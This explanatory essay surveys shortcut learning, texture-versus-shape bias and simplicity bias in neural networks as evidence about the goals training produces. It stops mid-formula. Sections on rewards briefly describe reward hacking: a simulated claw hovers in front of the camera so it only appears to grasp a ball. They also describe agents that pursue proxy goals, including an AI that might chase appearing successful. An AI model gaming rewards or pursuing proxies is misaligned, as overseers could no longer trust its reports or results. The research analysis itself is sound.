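# Shortcut learning and simplicity bias as evidence about the goals neural networks learn

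## What a shortcut is, and why it might matter for goals

A neural network that labels photographs can learn to recognise cows by the grass they stand on. Most photographs of cows show pasture, so the network gets most cows right, and the mistake stays hidden until it sees a cow somewhere else, such as on a beach. Machine-learning researchers call a rule like this a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails when a correlation in that data breaks. Shortcuts are a practical problem wherever people rely on trained networks, such as in hospitals. They also matter to the debate about whether people will be able to control advanced AI. Some researchers treat them as evidence about goals, reasoning that if training meant to produce a cow detector produces a grass detector, then training meant to give an AI system a certain goal might instead give it a correlate of that goal that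 is easier to learn.

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, who use it only as an illustration. They gave a commercial image tagger one photograph of cows in an Alpine pasture and two of cows at the shore. It labelled the first "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of the others. Their main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from locations not in its training data. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%. Errors still more than doubled at new locations with most of the scenery gone, so background is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera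 type also change from place to place.

Another popular version, in which a network tells cows from camels by green and beige landscapes, is a thought experiment that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to explain what makes a correlation spurious. They call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in future the way it held in the past. If 80% of cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference is a hint that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

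Much larger models have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected mistakes that OpenAI's GPT-4o made on questions about real images, kept those caused by a spurious correlation, and sorted them into 124 types. The best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly. Because the test comes from one model's errors, that figure shows how hard such cases are but not how common they are.

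### How training selects a rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. During training, the network turns an image into a guess, a loss function measures how far the guess is from the label a person supplied, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next guess. This process repeats over many thousands of batches of images. The labels give the right answer for each image, such as "cow", but don't explain what makes something a cow.

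A feature here is any property of the input that a network can compute and use, such as an object's outline or the colour behind it. Designers usually want decisions to rest on a particular feature, the intended feature. But the optimiser has access only to the loss, and a rule built on some other feature may reduce the loss just as much. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, give functions that both score well on the training data but give different answers on some other data. Which setting training returns depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values, and partly on the inductive bias, which is everything in the architecture and training method that makes a network favour one fitting rule over another.

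The usual test of a trained network cannot distinguish between such rules. Engineers set aside a random part of their data before training and test the network on it afterwards. Statisticians call this an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so both sets contain the same correlations. An out-of-distribution test uses data from a systematically different source, where the correlation may be absent.

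### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules into four sets, each inside the one before, and illustrates them with the task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

- All possible rules, most of them useless. "Answer star if there is a white pixel" belongs here and nowhere further in, because every picture contains white pixels.
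- Rules that give the right answers on the training pictures, including rules that merely memorise them.
- Rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. Shortcuts get this far.
- The intended rule, which goes on working out of distribution.

The experiment's training set held 4,000 pictures, half of stars and half of moons. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, moons in the top left or bottom right, and the stars were larger. At least three rules therefore belong to the third set: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels. A fully connected network with three layers reached 100% accuracy in training. When the experimenters scattered the shapes over the whole canvas, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, because it had learned to classify by location.

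This kind of network can easily use location because each unit in its first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. It can tell stars from moons by adding up the pixels, weighted positively in the two star quarters and negatively in the two moon quarters. Recognising a star by its outline, wherever it lies, takes far more computation. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole picture, and the one in this experiment then averaged their responses over all positions, which discards most information about location. It scored 100% both in training and on the scattered shapes.

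The second 100% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test moved the shapes but didn't change their sizes, so a network that counted white pixels would also have passed. Geirhos and colleagues point out that randomising size would expose such a network. An out-of-distribution test can only reveal a shortcut if it breaks the correlation the shortcut relies on, and someone has to think of the shortcut before they can design that test.

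Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right answer, either. People expect the network to use shape because they classify by shape themselves. The fully connected network did generalise, since it applied the location rule to pictures it had never seen. Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcut failures in general as generalisation in an unintended direction. This differs from a failure to generalise, and the difference becomes important once the trained system can act.

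### Many rules, one score

Some shortcuts are the best a network could do with its data. Doctors often draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and an earlier study found that a cancer classifier relied heavily on these marks. The marks reflect the doctor's judgment, which may be based on things the photograph doesn't show, so a network that ignored them would do worse on the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and distinguishes it from underspecification, where several different rules fit the training data equally well. In underspecification, one of those rules is good, but nothing in training favors it over the others.

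D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, not β and D separately. For example, a β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10, but the two pairs predict different epidemics. In the researchers' simulation, two pairs that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, and which pair the fitting procedure found depended on its starting value.

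To look for the same thing in deep learning, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. On the usual test the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so they looked interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 24 times as large, and a copy's rank on the usual test poorly predicted its rank on the pixelated one. The size of the effect varies considerably with the test. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and poses, the spread was only about double that on the usual test.

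How much a model relies on a particular shortcut can also vary in this way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, again varying only the seeds. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard measure. But when the researchers compared each version's association of professions with men or women to American employment statistics, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

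This complicates what the stars and moons example suggests. If the inductive bias strongly favours one feature, retraining should produce the same shortcut every time, and an engineer who understood the bias could predict it. If the bias is weak, the outcome depends more on chance. Both happen, so the implications for goals vary. Under a strong bias, we should expect the network to learn an easy correlate of the intended goal, while under a weak bias the learned goal would be hard to predict and may or may not be easy to learn.

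### Representing, using and pursuing

People who hear about the cow on the beach tend to say that the network "doesn't know what a cow is", which combines three claims that each need their own evidence.

One claim is that the network lacks the concept: no pattern of activity inside it tracks the presence of a cow as opposed to the presence of grass. To check, researchers look inside. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks to classify pictures by shape, texture or colour alone, froze them, and fitted a simple linear decoder to their internal activity. A network trained on one of these features still carried recoverable information about the other two, less than before training but more than chance. So a network can represent a feature that is no use for its task. (Recoverable information is a low bar for having a concept. The decoder could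 read colour perfectly from one layer of a network that had received no training at all.)

Another claim is that the output does not depend on the concept. If so, replacing the cow with something else and leaving the meadow as it was would not change the label, whether or not the network represents the cow. We can test this by changing the input and watching the output, as in the example of the scattered stars and moons. The beach photographs are also evidence about what the tagger's output depends on, but they don't show whether some part of the network represented the cow.

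The remaining claim, that the system pursues something else, makes little sense for an image classifier, because it requires a system that acts and a classifier only outputs a label. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) attribute internally represented goals only to systems that consistently select their behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Under Shah and colleagues' weaker definition, behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, whatever process inside the system produces it. A reflex to move right would meet this definition but not the first, so evidence that a system behaves as if it had a goal does not show that it plans towards one.

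*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes an imaginary cleaning robot that illustrates the difference between what a system knows and what it pursues. The robot's objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well and scores well. Later it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. It could do this even if it represented cleanliness accurately and used that knowledge to predict when its owner would complain, because its objective would still be to collect dust.

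### From labels to rewards

Systems that act often learn by reinforcement learning. The network, called an agent, chooses actions in an environment, a reward function written or trained by the designers returns a number, and the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Reward replaces the label and leaves a similar gap, because it depends on what the agent does and not on the objective behind it. A proxy goal is one that differs from the intended goal but earns high reward in training because the two are correlated. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

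The reward in that game was correct. Goal misgeneralization is when a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. In reward hacking, the agent instead exploits a flaw in how reward is given, earning it in a way the designers did not intend. Ngo and colleagues recount an experiment in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning, but in reward hacking the training signal itself rewards the wrong behavior. The example of the cow on the grass is closer to the coin example because its labels were correct.

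Networks that learn from labels often settle on a feature that is easier to extract than the intended one, so long as the two coincide in the training data. Reinforcement learning likewise keeps whatever scores well, and many different goals would lead an agent to the same high-scoring behaviour. Complex environments contain many proxies for the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect the proxies that agents learn to be easier to learn than the intended objective, in part because a proxy can rest on features that are simpler or that the inductive bias favours, for which they cite Geirhos and colleagues. Situations in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour may be rare in training, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that, if they are rare enough, an agent can come close to the highest expected reward while pursuing the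 proxy. The 2026 forum post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* treats goal misgeneralization, shortcut learning and spurious correlations as names for one sort of problem. On this view, an AI system trained to be helpful and honest would be liable to acquire an easier-to-learn goal that coincided with those qualities in training, such as appearing successful, and would keep pursuing it, with its abilities intact, when the two no longer coincided.

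## Texture and shape in image classifiers

One of the most influential experiments on shortcuts tested whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture, a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur. People mostly use shape. Many researchers used to assume that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) did the same, combining edges into parts such as wheels, and parts into whole objects. If the networks use texture instead, they have learned to rely on a feature that their designers didn't have in mind.

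### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested four CNNs trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They first removed texture by turning photographs into silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these, but this was weak evidence that they relied on texture, because networks often fail on images that differ from their training data. So the team made cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs but combine the shape of one category with the texture of another.

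The experiment used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, clock and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Some textures were close-ups, such as an elephant's skin. Those for manufactured objects showed many of the objects together, such as bottles side by side. The pictures were limited to ones that all four networks classified correctly. A style transfer algorithm then combined the objects with the textures, keeping the contours of the object picture and copying the surface statistics of the texture picture. This produced 1,280 images, and the analysis left out the 80 in which shape and texture came from the same category. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, labelled one image of a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with a confidence of 64%.

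Ten people saw the same images in a laboratory, each for a fifth of a second. Visual noise followed each image, which limits how long the brain can keep processing it. The participants then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The experimenters told them there was no right or wrong answer.

The measure of interest is the shape bias, which counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

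shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, such as "bicycle" for the cat with elephant skin. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a CNN could learn to use shape by repainting every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer indicates the category, but outlines mostly survive. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested a network that only sees patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are far too small to show an object's outline. Its top-five accuracy was 70% on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% when it was trained and tested on the stylized version. A network can therefore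 classify most of the original photographs without global shape, but not the stylized ones. The team concluded that the texture bias comes from the training data, not the architecture, and suggested that texture is a shortcut.

### What moves the bias

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested another possible explanation, that texture is easier than shape for a CNN to learn, whatever the data. The researchers trained some networks to label conflict images by shape and others to label them by texture. If CNNs were inherently biased towards texture, the networks learning texture should have needed less data or less time. The cleanest comparison used Navon figures, large letters made up of small copies of another letter, in which shape and texture differ only in scale. Both ResNet-50 and AlexNet learned the large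 letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so from fewer examples and in less time. The researchers were more cautious about their results on style-transfer images, because nobody knows how much shape and texture information survives style transfer.

Part of the bias towards texture in networks trained on ImageNet comes from random cropping, a routine training step. To add variety, engineers usually train on random crops of each photograph, sometimes as small as 8% of its area. A small crop of a dog contains plenty of fur but seldom the dog's outline. When Hermann and colleagues took crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Distorting the colours, blurring and adding noise to many of the training images also raised it, and combining these changes raised it further. A ResNet-50 trained for longer with all of them, on random crops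 that covered at least 64% of the picture, had a shape bias of 62.2% without using paintings, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes another way to change the training images, modelled on how human sight develops.

Changing the architecture had less effect. Replacing convolution with local attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary network. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%, no better than the rest. But these designs cover a narrow range. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports a much higher shape bias for a CNN with very large filters than for CNNs with the usual 3 × 3 filters. Architecture probably matters when it changes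 how much of the image the network can process at once.

The accuracy that Hermann and colleagues lost suggests that texture is often worth using. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog with similar shapes, and telling them apart takes texture. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared an ordinary CNN with a shape-biased version of it. The shape-biased one did better by 3.1 percentage points on sketches and 2.1 on silhouettes, but on dog breeds its accuracy was 45.0% against 71.5%. It would be odd to call fur a shortcut there, since fur is part of what distinguishes one breed from another, and that correlation is unlikely to break. (Sawada and colleagues still call texture bias inherent to convolutional architectures, which is hard to square with the 81% that an unchanged ResNet-50 reached on different data.)

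### Removing a feature instead

The cue-conflict images became the standard test of whether classifiers rely on texture or shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the test overstates both the networks' reliance on texture and people's reliance on shape. They argue that style transfer doesn't isolate texture, because it also carries over colours and fragments of shape, so an answer counted as texture may depend on those. It also spreads the texture over the whole image, while the object takes up only part of it. Since a CNN adds up evidence across positions, this gives the texture category an advantage. They also note that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

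In a 2018 control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures out along an object's silhouette and left the background white. The CNNs' texture bias weakened, as expected if the textured background had contributed to it, although the team found these images harder to interpret. In a second control experiment that year, participants told to ignore shape and click on the texture category still showed a substantial shape bias. This suggests a strong habit of relying on shape, but if the screen showed the same icons, they could still have contributed to the bias.

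Burgert and colleagues instead suppress one feature at a time in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy remains. They remove global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up smaller structures such as an ear or a wheel, which they call local shape. A bilateral filter reduces texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges, and conversion to grey removes colour. They applied these changes to 800 photographs from 16 categories and tested 20 people, who chose among written category names instead of icons. The table gives the share of original accuracy that the people and each model kept. CLIP, in the last row, is a model trained to match images with captions.

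| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 loses a fifth of its accuracy when texture is suppressed and nearly three quarters when local shape is suppressed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence. But it doesn't always, since EfficientNet, a fairly recent CNN, kept only 24% of its accuracy without local shape. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

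### Preference and reliance

The two methods measure different quantities, so these results can differ from those of the cue-conflict experiment without contradicting them. Conflict images measure preference, or which cue decides the answer when the cues disagree, while suppression measures reliance, or how much accuracy depends on a cue when nothing contradicts it.

Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for each category. A photograph of a cat supplies three units of evidence from the fur and two from the outline, and one unit is enough for the right answer. If we give this classifier a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, "elephant" wins by three to two. Texture would win every such conflict, so the classifier's shape bias would be 0%. Yet it would still recognise every cat with its fur smoothed away, because the outline alone is enough. People show a similar gap between the two tests.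 They follow shape in 96% of conflicts, but cutting an image into nine tiles and shuffling them, which wrecks the object's overall shape, reduces their accuracy by only 3%.

Whether reliance or preference matters more depends on how the world changes after training. Reliance on a cue predicts what a network does when the cue disappears, and preference for it predicts what the network does when the cue is misleading. The cow on the beach involves some of both, since the grass is gone and the sand is associated with other objects. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin is closer to a pure conflict, because the coin and the end of the level were both still there, in different places. A finding that networks can manage without texture therefore offers limited reassurance about their goals, because a system could be able to act on the intended goal and still follow the proxy whenever the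 two disagree.

The two papers also agree more than their titles suggest. A standard ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy on images cut into nine pieces and shuffled, so it relies mostly on local detail, as Geirhos and colleagues thought. The papers disagree about whether to call that detail texture or shape, but the distinction is vague, since a leopard's spots, for example, could count as either.

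### Replies to the challenge

Comparing 80% with 28% also assumes that the treatments were equally severe, and they may not have been. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture in an image, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape.

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the suppression of texture and of shape on the same scale. They blurred images to suppress texture and warped them smoothly to suppress shape. They then described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and computed J, the variation in those measurements between categories divided by the variation within them. They defined damage as 1 − J(treated) / J(clean), so zero means that the measurements separate the categories as well as before.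 At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy to blurring than to warping, which suggests that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

This reply is weaker than it first appears, because Jiang and colleagues changed the treatment of shape as well as the scale. They warped pictures, whereas Burgert and colleagues had shuffled them. Even at Jiang and colleagues' sample settings, before any matching, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping, so much of the reversal may come from the new treatment rather than the matching. Blur also removes more of the shape than a bilateral filter does. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the treatments, models and measurements they chose, and they don't regard the conflict and suppression results as inherently contradictory.

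In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) find that the cues in the conflict images are hard to identify, especially the textures. When people had to name the texture, their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shape. CNNs free to choose among all of ImageNet's categories named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%, so most of their answers matched neither. The usual procedure hides this because it restricts the choice to a few categories and then takes a ratio, so a model that correctly names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that names 80% and 20%.

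As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built a test that presents each cue in a pure form. It uses 20 categories in which either shape or texture is distinctive, and scores how highly the network ranks the right category. ResNet-50 scored almost equally on the two cues, with a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images. But this test measures which cues a network can use, not which one it follows when they conflict. The lower figure therefore doesn't refute the original finding about conflicts, though it does undermine the inference that ResNet-50 has learned little about shape. Hermann and colleagues had already found shape information in the hidden layers of texture-biased networks.

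### Larger and newer models

Most of this dispute is about CNNs trained on ImageNet. Many later models answer by shape far more often on the original conflict images. These include vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let each patch draw on information from all the others. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called ViT-22B and reported the closest match to human shape bias at that time. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) compared ViT-22B with image generators they had turned into classifiers. For two of these, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added noise to a picture, had the generator reconstruct it once for each candidate category, and chose the category whose reconstruction was closest to the original.

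| Model | Shape bias on the original conflict images |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 21% |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 42% |
| CLIP, with 80 wordings of each category name | 57% |
| CLIP, with one wording | 80% |
| ViT-22B, trained on 4 billion images | 87% |
| Parti, Stable Diffusion and Imagen (image generators) | 92%, 93% and 99% |
| People | 96% |

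Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, fall in the middle. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8% when the models chose from a list of categories. Most scored higher than the CLIP model that many of them use to process images, which scored roughly 60%. By changing only the wording of the prompt, they lowered one model's shape bias to 49% and raised it to 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. That model's image encoder evidently passes on both shape and texture, and the prompt affects which one determines the answer. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, several generations behind the current ones.

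The texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues found comes from a particular combination of dataset, training recipe and architecture, not from neural networks as such, and it can return wherever that combination does. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image encoders still mostly followed texture on a new set of conflict images, but adding language guidance during training shifted them towards shape. As evidence about goals, this counts against the idea that training always leads networks to rely on the same easily learned feature. It fits better with the view that the outcome depends on how easily the network can extract each feature (its availability) and on which features help it perform well on the training data.

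The high scores may not reflect a better grasp of shape. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine texture. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) took an ordinary CLIP model with a shape bias of 60% and blurred or shrank its test images, without retraining it. Its shape bias rose as the blurring increased, and they conclude that the loss of fine detail can account for Imagen's score. This explanation works less well for Stable Diffusion and Parti, which received larger images and still scored above 90%. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also finds that generative models lean towards shape, with large differences between kinds of object.

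Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, devised a test that a model can't pass just by ignoring texture. They generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square patches are arranged to form two different objects, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model scores only if it recognises both. Training on stylized images, which greatly raises shape bias, made little or no difference to this score. The 81% shape bias that ResNet-50 reached after such training may therefore be due more to reduced sensitivity to texture than to a new ability to recognise whole objects.

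Some newer models have that ability. The best of the 86 models that Doshi and colleagues tested came close to human performance, and most of those at the top had learned from captions or from images without labels. Two vision transformers of the same size both had about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, but the one trained on category labels recognised both pictures in 24% of pairs, while the one trained with language did so in 78%.

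A classifier that really does rely more on shape can still use other shortcuts. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tested classifiers built from later versions of Stable Diffusion, the generator that scored 93% in the table. These classifiers were substantially more prone than a CLIP model to rely on an object's background, the same kind of cue that misled the image tagger about cows.

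## Simplicity bias

Researchers can't easily use photographs to study why networks prefer one feature to another, because nobody can say exactly how much harder an outline is to compute than a patch of fur. They therefore build artificial datasets in which they set the difficulty of each feature themselves. Networks trained on such data tend to learn simple functions or features among those that fit, a tendency called simplicity bias. Some researchers use it to explain shortcuts, and others to explain why neural networks work at all. Researchers also mean different things by "simple", which affects what their experiments can show.

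### What counts as simple

A decision boundary is the line or surface where a classifier's answer switches from one class to another. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that gives the best accuracy the feature allows. (This is a different Shah from the co-author of *Goal Misgeneralization*.) Suppose the feature is an animal's brightness. If every pale animal is a swan and every dark one a bear, a single cut on the brightness scale separates the classes. If polar bears are the palest, swans slightly darker and brown bears the darkest, separating swans from bears takes two cuts, so the feature is less simple.

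Another definition applies to a whole function and not to a single feature. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can compute this in general, so researchers substitute a measure of how well the string compresses. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied such a measure to a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible settings, so a function is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 of them, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers didn't train the network. They set its parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice.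 Instead some came up over and over, and all the frequent ones had short descriptions. This fits an upper bound from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the upper bound on a function's probability by the same factor.

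Under a third definition, a function is simple if it has low frequency, meaning that its output changes slowly as its input changes. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, added together ten sine waves, with between 5 and 50 cycles over the same interval, and trained a six-layer network to reproduce the sum. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as large as the slowest. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time proportional to the square of the frequency, so a wave with 50 cycles would take a hundred times as long to learn as one with 5. Image classifiers show the same bias. However, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that changes to training that raised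 accuracy produced functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class.

The parity function shows how far these definitions can diverge. It takes a row of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones is odd. Its description is very short, however long the row, but changing any single digit changes the answer, so the function is as jagged as possible. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) treats a parity over k digits as the analogue of a wave of frequency k. According to *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025), standard training fails to learn the parity of a whole row even at moderate lengths, a failure that frequency predicts but description length doesn't.

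*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) gives another such case, a specially built model for which the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is more complex to implement than a random lookup table. Description length is a property of the task, but how hard the task is for a network also depends on how the network's parameters produce functions. (*Scheming AIs* (2023) makes a similar distinction for the simplicity of goals, between the length of the shortest program for a goal and the number of parameters a network uses to represent it.) Difficulty also depends on the data. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies are easier to learn when the data lie on a surface of complicated shape within the input space.

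Measures of simplicity may rarely disagree outside constructed examples. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what "simple" means but expects most of the measures to correlate strongly in practice. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several did for their small network, though the measures differed in which regularities they captured.

### One simple feature against 249

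Shah and colleagues' datasets avoid most of this trouble, because their simple features are simple in all three senses. Each data point is a list of 50 numbers, each of which is a feature. In a linear feature, one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other has values between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a slab feature, the classes alternate in bands along the line, so a 5-slab has five bands and needs four cuts. The main dataset has one linear feature and 49 5-slabs, and any one of the 50 is enough to label every point correctly. The team rotated the data before training so that no feature corresponded to a single input. A classifier that used all 50 features would be the most robust, because changing its answer would require altering many of them at once.

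To find out which features a trained network uses, the team replaces each test point's linear value with that of a randomly chosen point and leaves its other values unchanged. The other point belongs to the wrong class about half the time, so a network that relies only on the linear feature will fall to 50% accuracy, while one that ignores it will keep the same accuracy. The team then keeps each point's linear value and replaces all its slab values with those of a randomly chosen point.

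Replacing the linear value reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while replacing the slabs changed neither the predicted labels nor the scores behind them. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. When the dataset had one 5-slab and many 7-slabs, the networks used only the 5-slab, so the bias is toward the simpler feature even when it isn't linear. With one linear feature and 249 slabs, a network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the linear feature, even when all 249 slabs indicated the other class.

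The networks could have learned the slabs, because when Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using slabs alone. They also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab and many inputs of pure noise. The weight on the linear feature ends up roughly √d times as large as the slab weight, where d is the number of inputs, and the slab weight hardly moves from its random starting value. The proof covers a fixed number of training steps, so it doesn't rule out the slab weight catching up later, although the network makes almost no errors by the end of those steps.

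Another dataset stacks a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, with every 0 above a car and every 1 above a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy by using the digit, and replacing the vehicle had no effect on them. One of the four reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, so the photograph contains nearly enough information for the task. But the digit is both simpler and easier for a network to classify correctly, so a preference for accuracy would lead to the same choice.

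A noisy version of the slab data separates the two preferences. For 10% of the points, the linear value is random between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of class. A classifier that uses only this feature has to guess on those points, so it can't do better than 95%. The other features are 7-slabs, each of which predicts the class perfectly. Fully connected networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and replacing the linear value reduced their accuracy to 50%. Without the linear feature, networks of these sizes scored 100%. Adding a simple but slightly unreliable feature therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and an extensive search over training settings didn't recover the loss.

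The same networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training data. The linear feature can account for only about 95% of the training examples, so the networks must have fitted most of the rest in some other way, presumably by memorising them. A linear rule with a list of exceptions takes longer to describe than a 7-slab rule without any. So by description length, the networks did not find the simplest function that fitted the data. They seem instead to have learned the simplest feature early and then corrected its errors, so the order of learning matters.

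### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rare one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the idea into a general account of why networks miss useful features. The cause lies in the loss function. Most classifiers train on the logistic loss or its extension to many classes, cross-entropy. With two classes, the loss on one example is

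log(1 + e^(−m))

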